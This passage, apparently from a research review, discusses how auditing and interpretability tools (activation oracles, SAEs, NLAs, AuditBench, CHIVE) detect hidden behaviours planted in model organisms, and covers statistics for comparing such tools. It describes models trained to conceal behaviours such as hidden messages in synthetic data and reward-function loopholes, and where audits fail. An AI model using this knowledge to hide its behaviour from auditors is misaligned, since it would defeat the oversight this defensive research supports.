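| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts | 75.2% | 0.687 |

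The highest probability is 20 times the lowest. The strength of the behaviour can't explain this, because the model that mentioned submarines most often had the lowest score. The table omits the document-trained versions, which the researchers excluded because a language model could often guess the behaviour from those versions' ordinary answers.

No training method was consistently the easiest to audit. Integrated DPO came last or second to last with oracles and steering for nearly every behaviour and base model, but it had the highest logit-lens score among the Italian-food models. Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed the ranking of the training methods.

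The oracles succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time on directly trained models but only 16.3 per cent on students distilled from trained teachers. Their success rate was lowest, at 5.6 per cent, on students of DPO-trained teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student learns the behaviour from answers in the teacher's normal style, so it isn't trained on the unnatural text that makes other organisms easy to read. This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The oracles did well on students of teachers that had only been given instructions, although some of those students also showed the behaviour where they shouldn't.

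Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, oracle success fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues, who found that mixing removes most of the trace. One possible reason is that mixing weakens the behaviour and the trace together, and the extra training needed to restore the behaviour also restores the trace.

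### Could the differences be noise?

Szablewski and colleagues checked each judge by giving it reports on models trained to have a different behaviour from the one it was looking for. For the oracles, the rate of false matches was no more than 6.4 per cent. The average of 41.1 per cent is far above that, but the 5.6 per cent for students of DPO-trained teachers is hardly distinguishable from it. Sparse autoencoders did so poorly on this check that the researchers left them out of the main results. Only 1 of 12 models scored above the noise level, with a score of 0.062 against 0.057.

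Each OLMo cake model had three versions that differed only in the order of the training data, so differences between their scores reflect chance in training. The interpretability scores barely changed within almost every set of three, and even the exceptions varied much less than scores did between training methods. Three values give only a rough estimate of the spread for one method, but the seven sets can be pooled. If the true spread is the same for all seven methods, its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the pooled estimate.

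This check is weak because the interpretability methods mostly failed on the cake models. Scores that are always near zero can't vary much, so the noise between versions might be larger for the submarine models, where the twentyfold difference appeared. The paper also acknowledges that its intervals for the oracles are too narrow, because they treat related verdicts as independent and don't account for the selection of the best layer.

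Both base models have only about one billion parameters, and none of the three behaviours resembles deception or sabotage. The integrated method altered only one stage of training. The study is good evidence that the training method can change a result greatly, but it doesn't show how much the result would change for a large model with a dangerous behaviour.

### The same problem in a larger model

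AuditBench shows a similar dependence in a model with 70 billion parameters. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained on documents and then taught secrecy by imitation. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. Both groups have the same 14 behaviours, so the choice of behaviours can't explain the gap.

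The training also changed whether tools helped. This table gives the average effect of the five tools that read or change activations, compared with the default chat agent:

| Data for the behaviour | Training for secrecy | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation | About 0 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

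These tools would seem to help the agent if tested only on the first group, and to hinder it if tested only on the last. On the last group, no tool of any kind beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points.

Even the benchmark's best tool, scaffolded text completion, depended heavily on the training data. It succeeded on 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs in the two document-trained groups, but its overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the transcript-trained models. The document-trained models had been trained to continue raw text, which is also what the tool has them do.

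Szablewski and colleagues matched how strongly their models showed each behaviour, but AuditBench did not. Part of the gap between 51.3 and 22.2 per cent may therefore come from weaker behaviours rather than better-hidden ones.

### When there is no clean original

Tests on model organisms usually give an activation oracle another advantage, because researchers train it on the original model, which lacks the planted behaviour. A developer auditing a real model may have no version without the behaviour, since some behaviours emerge gradually or during the earliest stage of training.

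Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained one oracle on an OLMo model that already favoured Italian food and another on a model that already brought up submarines. Each oracle did much worse than an ordinary one at finding its own base model's behaviour in other organisms. But each found the other behaviour about as well as the ordinary oracle did, so neither was a poor oracle in general. The researchers saw the same weakness in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, with organisms that hide a secret word.

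Their tentative explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore whatever doesn't help it answer its training questions, which are about the text that the target model is reading. If the target's preference for Italian food is present in every training example but never affects the right answer, the oracle learns to ignore it. It then also ignores the preference in the models it audits.

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that this is a worst case, because their base models had the full behaviour from the start. An oracle trained on an early version of a model might still detect a behaviour that grew stronger later. Until someone tests this, an oracle's success with a clean original model is weak evidence about how well it would work in audits without one.

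### Does the organism show the behaviour?

An auditor can't fairly lose marks for missing a behaviour that the organism hardly has. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. They needed clear examples to test their own auditing method, which trains a small share of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour and sees how readily the model adopts it. They preregistered two conditions, meaning that they recorded them before seeing the results:

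- The organism must show the behaviour in more than 50 per cent of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it.
- The lower end of the 95% bootstrap interval for the difference from untrained Qwen3-14B must be above 20 percentage points.

The first condition excludes rare behaviours, and the second excludes behaviours that the untrained model shows nearly as often. The second is stricter than requiring an estimated difference of 20 points. Suppose an organism shows a behaviour in 60 of 100 answers and the untrained model shows it in 30 of 100. The estimated difference is 30 points, but the normal interval runs from 17 to 43, so the organism fails. If the rates are the same in 400 answers from each model, the interval starts at 23 and the organism passes.

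Only 7 of the 13 passed. The six failures were flattery, self-promotion, deference to users, loyalty to Russia, hidden messages in synthetic data, and loopholes in the reward functions that the model writes for training other AI systems. A model can fail even if the training had an effect. A model trained to flatter may fail because ordinary chatbots flatter too, and a subtle loyalty may be designed to appear in fewer than half of the relevant answers.

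The result also doesn't carry over directly to the main benchmark, which uses a larger Llama model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of the benchmark's models showed their trained behaviour more often than Llama without that training, though that is a much weaker requirement. But the Qwen models that Kane and colleagues checked had the same kind of training as AuditBench's hardest group, transcripts followed by KTO. The agent may therefore have failed on some models in that group because their behaviours were weak. Reporting how often each model shows its behaviour, alongside the auditor's score, would let readers judge this.

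### Criteria for a realistic organism

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that affect an audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose comparing every organism with its base model on three criteria: whether it has the behaviour, whether it has kept its general abilities, and whether its outputs and activations still look natural. They measure these as follows:

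| What to check | Measure | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Rate on prompts with the trigger | High |
| Behaviour limited to its trigger | Rate on the same prompts without the trigger | Low |
| Knowledge | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | Same as base model |
| Conversation | Score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality | Same as base model |
| Natural reasoning | A judge's accuracy at telling the organism's written reasoning from the base model's | 50%, or chance |
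| Natural activations | Share of words decoded from δ that relate to the planted behaviour | 0% |

According to their review, the 2025 auditing game, AuditBench and the Lottery study reported only the rate of the behaviour. This is slightly unfair, because AuditBench also checks for unintended behaviours and for damage to instruction-following, and the Lottery study checked that its models wrote coherently.

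Some organisms do badly on these measures. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published models trained by imitation to follow a hidden decision rule. On a scale where the base model scores 100 per cent, these averaged 86 per cent for conversation and 47 per cent for natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the loss. In a set of medical organisms they built themselves, mixing in general chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. They recommend DPO, no chat data unless there is another reason for it, and a final step that moves the organism's weights part of the way back to the base model's:

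new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × organism weights

In one example, q = 0.8 left the rate of the behaviour unchanged, while q of 0.6 or less weakened it too much.

The measures also seem to be related to how well auditing tools work, but the direction varies. Among 19 Lottery models, those with better general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens (rank correlation 0.76). Among the medical organisms, those with better medical knowledge revealed more about a planted racial bias through the Jacobian lens (0.49), but those with better chat quality revealed less about a planted gender bias (−0.40). These correlations don't show that preserving abilities changes how well the tools work, and the 19 Lottery models share only three behaviours.

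The criterion for natural activations can also make organisms unrealistically hard to audit. If organisms are selected because their activation differences reveal nothing, tools that read those differences will look bad. This is fair if real hidden behaviours leave no such traces, but nobody knows how often they leave them.

### What one organism can show

Suppose that an auditor's success rate on one behaviour varies between training methods with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Researchers pick one method at random, train one organism and run the auditor n times. If the success rate is near 50 per cent, a single run has a standard deviation of 50 points. As an estimate of the auditor's average success across training methods, their score has a typical error of:

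√(25² + 50²/n)

This is 28 points with 16 runs and 25 points with 1,000. As with repeated runs on one behaviour, the extra runs reduce only the second term. An interval calculated from the 1,000 runs would extend 3 points each way, but it would describe the auditor's success on that organism alone.

If the auditor succeeds, it can find this behaviour in a model trained this way. If it fails on an organism that clearly shows the behaviour, that is a counterexample to any claim that it finds the behaviour however the model was trained. Neither result gives its success rate on models trained differently. AuditBench found that a tool can help auditors on models trained one way and hinder them on models trained another way.

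Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on model organisms trained by many methods, including distillation, and matched for the strength of the behaviour. This would show whether a result holds when the training method changes. An average over those organisms would still depend on which methods the researchers included.

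## What is gained by comparing methods on the same cases?

When researchers test two auditors on the same cases, an unusually hard or easy set shifts both scores in the same direction. Much of the luck in choosing the cases therefore cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. If each auditor has its own set of cases, the difference includes the luck from both sets.

Statisticians call a comparison on shared cases "paired". Researchers also use the word for a different design, in which every positive case has a closely matched negative one, as in Jakkli and colleagues' missing-information task. A test can use either design without the other. Sharing cases makes the comparison between two auditors more precise, while matching stops an auditor from scoring well by noticing an irrelevant difference between positives and negatives, such as their topic.

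### Where the gain comes from

Let A and B be the results of two methods on one case, and let a and b be their distances from their own averages. Since (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, averaging over all cases gives:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive when the methods tend to succeed on the same cases and zero when each method has its own randomly chosen cases.

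Suppose an agent succeeds on 35 per cent of cases without a tool and on 45 per cent with it, and that the results overlap like this:

| | Succeeds with tool | Fails with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without tool | 30% | 5% |
| Fails without tool | 15% | 50% |

The two variances are 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, which add up to 0.475. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.1425. Testing both methods on the same cases therefore reduces the variance of the difference from 0.475 to 0.475 − 2 × 0.1425 = 0.19. With 100 cases, the standard error falls from 6.9 to 4.4 percentage points.

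For yes/no results, the difference between two methods on one case is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they disagree. The variance of this difference is therefore the disagreement rate minus the squared difference in success rates. If the methods disagree on 20% of cases and their success rates differ by 10 percentage points, the variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19.

Using the same cases for each method removes only the variation caused by some cases being harder than others. Results still vary between runs on the same case. If an investigator agent finds a behaviour in half of its runs, two runs will give different results half the time. There is also no natural way to pair individual runs with a tool with individual runs without it. Researchers should therefore average the runs for each behaviour, with and without the tool, and then compare the averages.

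In AuditBench, scaffolded text completion beat the default agent by 22.5 points. If each tool's success rate has a standard error of 9.1 points, the figure calculated earlier for a within-cluster correlation of 0.5, the standard error of a difference between two tools is:

9.1 × √(2(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two tools' success rates across behaviours. If ρ is 0, the standard error is 12.9 points and the 22.5-point gap could be due to chance. If ρ is 0.8, the standard error is 5.8 points and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

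The correlation can also be low or negative. With Petri's summaries, the agent did much better on deference to users and much worse on animal welfare. If most behaviours showed large changes in opposite directions like these, the paired interval would be wider than the unpaired one, but it would still be the right one to report.

### How many cases each design needs

Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 35 to 45 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. With separate cases, p₁ and p₂ for the two success rates and p̄ for their average, each method needs:

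n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The term with 1.96 sets how large an observed difference must be to count as significant. The term with 0.84 puts the true difference far enough above that threshold for 80 per cent of tests to give a significant result. This requires 376 cases per method, or 752 results in total.

With shared cases, let d be the share of cases on which the methods disagree and δ the difference in success rates:

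n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

If the methods disagree on 20 per cent of cases, this gives 155 cases, or 310 results in total. The saving depends heavily on d:

| Cases on which the methods disagree | Shared cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (the minimum for a 10-point difference) | 77 |
| 20% | 155 |
| 30% | 234 |
| 40% | 312 |
| 48.5% (what unrelated results would give) | 379 |

Even in the last row, testing both methods on the same cases halves the number of cases researchers have to build. Model organisms are expensive, so this can matter more than the saving in runs. All of these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, rather than repeated runs on one planted behaviour.

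### Three paired tests

McNemar's test compares two methods on yes/no results. It ignores the cases on which both methods succeed or both fail, because these give no evidence about which is better. If the methods are equally good, each remaining case is equally likely to favour either one. In the example above, 100 cases would include 15 on which only the agent with the tool succeeds and 5 on which only the agent without it does. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have probability 0.04, so p = 0.04. A test that treats the same scores, 45 and 35 out of 100, as coming from separate sets of cases gives p = 0.15.

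The paired bootstrap works with any metric. Software draws cases at random with replacement, keeps both methods' results on each case together, and calculates the difference between the methods' scores. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences gives a 95 per cent confidence interval.

If the cases come in clusters, the software should draw whole clusters. For AuditBench, it would draw 14 behaviours with replacement and take all 64 runs of both tools on each one. Drawing single runs would treat them as independent, and drawing separately for each tool would lose the pairing. With only 14 clusters, the interval is still about 13 per cent too narrow, even if the differences between tools follow a normal distribution.

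DeLong's test compares two AUROCs, using the same shares as the DeLong interval: how much of the opposite class each case is correctly ranked against. Imagine a second auditor that gives the earlier example's three positives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and its three negatives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Model | First auditor's share | Second auditor's share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
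| Positive 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Positive 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Negative 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Negative 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AUROCs are 7/9 and 8/9, a difference of 0.11. The squared standard error of that difference is the variance of the positives' differences divided by 3, plus the same for the negatives:

SE² = 0.037/3 + 0.037/3 = 0.025, so SE ≈ 0.16

With separate cases it would be 0.29. DeLong's test assumes independent cases, so clustered results need the cluster bootstrap instead.

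### Is winning on 8 of 14 behaviours evidence?

Sheshadri and colleagues report that activation oracles beat the default agent on 8 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. According to their March 2026 summary, this count covers only the models that learned the behaviour from documents and learned by imitation to keep it secret. These models were the easiest of the four groups to audit. The group had one model per behaviour, with 16 runs per model.

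A sign test checks whether wins outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. It works like McNemar's test, with behaviours in place of cases. If there were no ties, the oracles won on 8 behaviours and lost on 6. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 79 per cent of the time. The oracles would have needed 12 wins out of 14 to reach significance.

The sign test leaves out ties, which are likely with only 16 runs because both agents may find a behaviour every time or never. The reported count doesn't separate ties from losses. With 8 wins and 2 losses, p would be 0.11, so the result would be significant only if at least five of the six behaviours that weren't wins were ties.

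Activation oracles and one kind of steering also had the most wins among five tools that read or change activations. If all five were useless, the best of them would still win on 8 or more behaviours about 92 per cent of the time, assuming no ties and independent results.

The sign test discards important information here because it ignores the size of each win. On the model with planted scepticism towards AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with oracles and 1 of 16 without. That win alone adds almost 6 percentage points to the average over 14 behaviours, and it is strong evidence that oracles help on that model. But the behaviour was one of the six that Sheshadri and colleagues used to tune their tools, and one large win is weak evidence of how often oracles would help with other behaviours.

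### CHIVE: predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers can test on far more cases if they don't have to plant the behaviours. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared three interpretability tools on unexpected behaviours that arose on their own. Nobody knows the full cause of such a behaviour, so the researchers judged explanations by counterfactual simulatability, the standard that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model would do if the input were different.

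Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), produces questions with measured answers:

1. The target model answers 4,714 prompts, 30 times each. About nine in ten prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30 per cent of the responses to a prompt. For each one it writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a response. This question stays the same throughout.
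3. An agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model counts how often the behaviour appears.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only investigations with at least 8 points out of 10 stay in.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the familiar names had caused most of these mistakes.

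Each test case is a claim that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They made no claims from edits whose measured change fell between those values.

The gap makes sampling error less likely to cause mistakes in the answer key. The difference between two rates near 50 per cent, each from 30 responses, has a standard error of 13 points. A measured change of 31 points could easily come from a true change of 20, but an edit with no effect would show a change of 50 points only if the sampling error were almost four standard errors.

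Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. The false claims sound plausible because they come from ideas the investigating agent thought worth testing. True and false claims from the same investigation share a transcript, so they are "paired" in the other sense, as matched cases.

For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers removed claims with a vague mechanism and balanced true and false ones, which left 1,637. They then removed effects that a second experiment didn't reproduce, which left 1,433, and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 (682 true and 612 false).

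### What the tools added

A predictor agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read each transcript and claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. The baseline predictor had nothing else to go on. The others could also call one tool up to five times:

- With the activation oracle, the predictor chose a part of the transcript and asked a question about the activations there.
- With the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), it chose up to 32 positions per call and got a written description of the activation at each.
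- With the sparse autoencoder (SAE), it chose up to 32 positions per call and got the 15 most active features at each, with a description of every feature.

No tool improved the predictions. The table gives results for Gemma. The AUROCs come from the paper, and their intervals use Hanley and McNeil's formula. The accuracy figures are calculated from how often each tool changed the predictor's yes/no answer, and in which direction:

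| Predictor | Accuracy | Change from baseline (paired 95% interval) | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 73.5% | | 0.814 (0.79 to 0.84) |
| Activation oracle | 72.6% | −0.9 points (−2.6 to +0.9) | 0.810 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| NLA | 71.3% | −2.2 points (−4.2 to −0.2) | 0.808 (0.78 to 0.83) |
| SAE | 71.5% | −2.0 points (−3.7 to −0.2) | 0.812 (0.79 to 0.84) |

The NLA changed about 170 of the predictor's 1,294 answers, roughly 71 from wrong to right and 99 from right to wrong. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.04, but these counts are estimated from rounded published percentages, so the exact p-value could be above or below 0.05.

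Most of the changes were towards "this edit won't matter". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones. This is partly a shift in the predictor's threshold, which affects accuracy more than AUROC. The evidence that the NLA and SAE made predictions worse is therefore weak, but the evidence against a sizeable benefit is much stronger.

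### How large an uplift could the test have missed?

The paired accuracy intervals allow an uplift of at most about 1 point for the activation oracle and exclude any uplift for the other two tools. The intervals treat claims as independent, although each investigation can contribute up to four. In the worst case, where all four claims from an investigation always give the same result, the intervals should be twice as wide, and the oracle's uplift could be as high as 2.6 points.

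For AUROC, Karvonen and colleagues report paired differences from the baseline of −0.005 for the oracle, −0.012 for the NLA and −0.005 for the SAE, and all three 95% bootstrap intervals include zero. (Their separate comparison of predictor models implies −0.006 for the NLA instead, which doesn't change the conclusion.) If pairing narrows the AUROC intervals about as much as it narrows the accuracy intervals, they extend roughly 0.02 each way, which excludes an uplift of 0.05 but not one of about 0.01.

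These limits apply to the average over all claims, so a tool could still help a lot with one rare kind of behaviour, as oracles did with the planted scepticism towards regulation.

### Replications

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with two other companies' models as the predictor. These are the AUROCs:

| Predictor model | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
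| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE, so how much a noisy tool hurts performance depends on how well the agent can ignore it. Testing only Gemini would have suggested that NLAs are harmful, while testing only GPT-5.5 would have suggested that they make almost no difference.

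The result also held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,497 claims, and for a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons in writing before it answers. It held with 2, 5 or 10 tool calls and with 16, 32 or 64 positions per call. On short transcripts, giving the predictor the NLA's description of every token at once didn't help either. There was still no uplift after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. This makes the result more convincing, because tuning usually inflates a tool's score.

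These repetitions rule out several specific explanations, such as a weak predictor or too few tool calls. But they don't count as many independent confirmations, because most reuse the same claims and all the claims come from one pipeline.

### Why the outputs didn't help

Each claim is about whether one thing causes another. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. A judge found an NLA description that stated the connection for only 3 of 479 sampled true claims.

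The judge found at least one weaker hint for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. These hints alone predicted the answer with an AUROC of 0.60. But they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed, and adding them to the baseline's predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. From the transcript alone, the predictor estimated a 56 per cent chance that changing this default would change the behaviour, and it did. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, the predictor lowered its estimate to 32 per cent.

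The NLA helped in another case. A user had pasted in decompiled code, and Gemma wrongly explained one odd expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code and put the chance that Gemma would repeat it with the expression alone at 25 per cent. But the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned preventing optimisation and never mentioned decompilation, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor raised its estimate to 72 per cent, and Gemma did repeat the mistake.

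### Objections to the test

The predictors could read the target's activations but not change them, and they couldn't send the target new prompts. These rules excluded steering and the scaffolded tools that did best on AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the answer key comes from editing a prompt, so a predictor with such tools could run the same experiment or something close to it. That justifies the rules, but it means the null result applies only to tools that read activations.

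Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The researchers therefore measure each tool's uplift over a baseline, which lets them compare tools without knowing that maximum. This works for ranking tools that help, but it is less informative when none do, because the baseline may already be so close to the maximum that no tool could improve on it.

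Other results in the paper suggest that Opus 4.8, given only the transcript, hadn't reached the limit of what can be predicted, though the improvement they show is small. The researchers trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of claims about the models' own behaviour. On claims that hadn't been filtered for quality, these models beat Opus by 0.015 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.027) and 0.033 (0.021 to 0.044). On the filtered claims, neither was clearly better. Activation tools gave no uplift even on unfiltered claims, although that test used Gemma as the target.

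A different model trained on the same claims about a target predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did, so the trained models' advantage probably didn't come from access to their own internals. For this task, knowing how a model usually behaves may therefore be more useful than having a description of its activations on one transcript.

Another objection is that leaving out borderline claims, where an edit moved a behaviour by 15 to 50 points, probably makes the test easier, and tools might help most on those cases. Karvonen and colleagues show that their quality filters don't explain the null result, but even the unfiltered set contains no edits in that range. Their best evidence on hard cases comes from the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, for which they kept only the 933 claims that the baseline gave a probability between 25 and 75 per cent. The baseline's AUROC fell from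 0.87 to 0.78, and the tools still added nothing. Measuring each rate with more responses would let researchers narrow the excluded range and include rarer behaviours, since an edit that removes a behaviour with a 30 per cent rate can't produce a 50-point change.

### Are the tools for generating hypotheses?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs, recommend using them to suggest explanations that researchers then check by other means. CHIVE supplies the explanation and covers only the step of judging whether it is right, so it could fail to measure the tools' main use.

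Karvonen and colleagues doubt that suggestions are what auditors lack. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses. They did this ten times per model and counted how often the published cause was among the first three:

| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
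|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result without saying so | It had already worked out the answer itself | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | It chooses the rhyme before writing the second line | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Keeps giving a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts | It memorised a wrong answer in training | 10/10 | 10/10 |

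This is a good reason to compare an NLA's suggestions with guesses from a model that has no tool. It is weaker evidence that the tools add nothing, because there are only four behaviours and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. Ten samples per behaviour show how reliably a model guesses these four causes, but they don't show how often it would guess others. A tool could also save work by showing which of several good guesses to test first, though CHIVE tested something close to this and found no benefit.

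Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be useful for suggesting what a model organism hides, or for scanning many transcripts for anything odd. In those tasks, the auditor doesn't start with a behaviour to explain.

### Why planted behaviours may be easier for these tools

All three kinds of tool have helped auditors find planted behaviours, at least on some models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools help because narrow training leaves traces in activations. An auditor can look for active concepts that are unrelated to the conversation. This works well on a model trained to hide a secret word, for example, because the word is active even when nothing in the prompt suggests it.

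The behaviours in CHIVE usually have a cause in the prompt, such as a parameter name. A tool's report that the concept is active gives the predictor no new information, because the word is already in the prompt. The predictor needs information about whether that word, out of everything in the prompt, caused the behaviour. The activations may not contain this information, or current tools may not extract it. Karvonen and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and suggest that tools trained on CHIVE's own data might do better.

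The explanation is plausible, but CHIVE differs from auditing games in two ways. Its behaviours are natural instead of planted, and its predictors judge a given claim instead of searching for an unknown behaviour. Researchers could separate the effects of these differences by creating CHIVE claims about model organisms. If the tools helped there, traces of narrow training would probably explain their success in auditing games, and if they didn't, the change of task would be the more likely explanation.

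## How large should an evaluation be, and how should it be laid out?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new interpretability tool raises an investigator agent's success rate by ten percentage points across planted behaviours. They must first decide how many behaviours to plant and how many times to run the agent on each one.

### Stating the claim

The claim is about planted behaviours in general, so the most important sample size is the number of behaviours. A claim about one model organism would need only repeated runs on that organism.

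The smallest difference worth detecting should depend on how people will use the tool. An uplift of ten percentage points means finding one more hidden behaviour in every ten, which a developer can weigh against the cost of the tool. A promising pilot study is a poor basis for choosing the smallest difference, because small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

The metric here is the share of runs in which the judge accepts the agent's finding, calculated for each behaviour and then averaged over behaviours. The baseline is the same agent with the same instructions, token limit and number of guesses, but without the tool.

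Also comparing the tool with the best existing one can change the conclusion. On AuditBench's model with planted scepticism towards AI regulation, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored 44 points higher than the default agent but 44 points lower than scaffolded text completion.

### How precise is an average uplift?

For each behaviour, researchers run the agent m times with the tool and m times without it, and subtract one success rate from the other. These differences vary because the tool really helps more with some behaviours than with others, and because runs on the same behaviour vary. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true uplift across behaviours. Let s² be the variance of a single run with the tool plus that of a single run without it, each measured within a behaviour and averaged over behaviours. With k behaviours, the average uplift has:

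variance = (τ² + s²/m)/k

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an uplift of δ at the 5 per cent level, researchers need roughly:

k = (1.96 + 0.84)² (τ² + s²/m)/δ²

Miller derives the same formula for two models answering the same questions. In his example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 6.6. Asking about 610 questions once each would also lower it to 7.5, with less than a third as many answers as asking 198 questions ten times.

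For the planning problem, suppose the success rate rises from 35 to 45 per cent and runs on the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5. Then s² is about 0.24. The value of τ is harder to guess. In AuditBench, Petri's summaries raised the success rate by 38 points on one behaviour and lowered it by 36 on another, though these two were extreme. A τ of 20 points seems a reasonable starting assumption.

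### Ten behaviours or a hundred?

With these values, here are two ways to use 500 runs with the tool and 500 without:

| | 10 behaviours, 50 runs each | 100 behaviours, 5 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the uplift | 6.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 95% interval around the estimate | ±15 points | ±6 points |
| Chance of detecting a 10-point uplift | 27% | 92% |
| Uplift detectable 80% of the time | 21 points | 8 points |

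The figures allow for the t distribution, which matters with only ten behaviours. Treating all the runs as independent would give a standard error of 3.1 points for both layouts and badly overstate the precision of the first.

Even with unlimited runs, an evaluation of ten behaviours would still have a standard error of 6.3 points. The advantage of 50 runs is a more precise estimate for each behaviour, since the uplift on a single behaviour typically has a standard error of 7 points with 50 runs and 22 with 5.

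The answer depends heavily on τ. These are the approximate numbers of behaviours needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point uplift:

| True uplift varies by (τ) | 5 runs each | 50 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 47 | 14 |
| 20 points | 71 | 37 |
| 30 points | 110 | 76 |

AuditBench tests each tool with 64 runs on each of 14 behaviours. If τ is 20 points, it has a 38 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point uplift and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 17-point uplift. It is therefore large enough to detect gains like the 22.5 points from scaffolded text completion, but too small for the planning problem.

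### Dividing the budget

A hundred behaviours cost more than ten, even with the same number of runs. Let b be the cost of building and checking one behaviour and c the cost of one run. The total cost is k(b + 2mc). Multiplying it by the variance removes k:

(τ² + s²/m)(b + 2mc) = τ²b + 2s²c + 2mτ²c + s²b/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of runs in each condition:

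m = (s/τ) × √(b/2c)

| Cost of one behaviour | Best number of runs in each condition | Behaviours needed to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 runs | 2 | 128 |
| 10 runs | 5 or 6 | About 65 to 70 |
| 50 runs | 12 | 49 |
| 200 runs | 24 | 41 |

The best m doesn't depend on the total budget, so extra money should go to more behaviours. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar result for its own measure of how judges respond to prompts, where the best number of test items grows in proportion to the budget.

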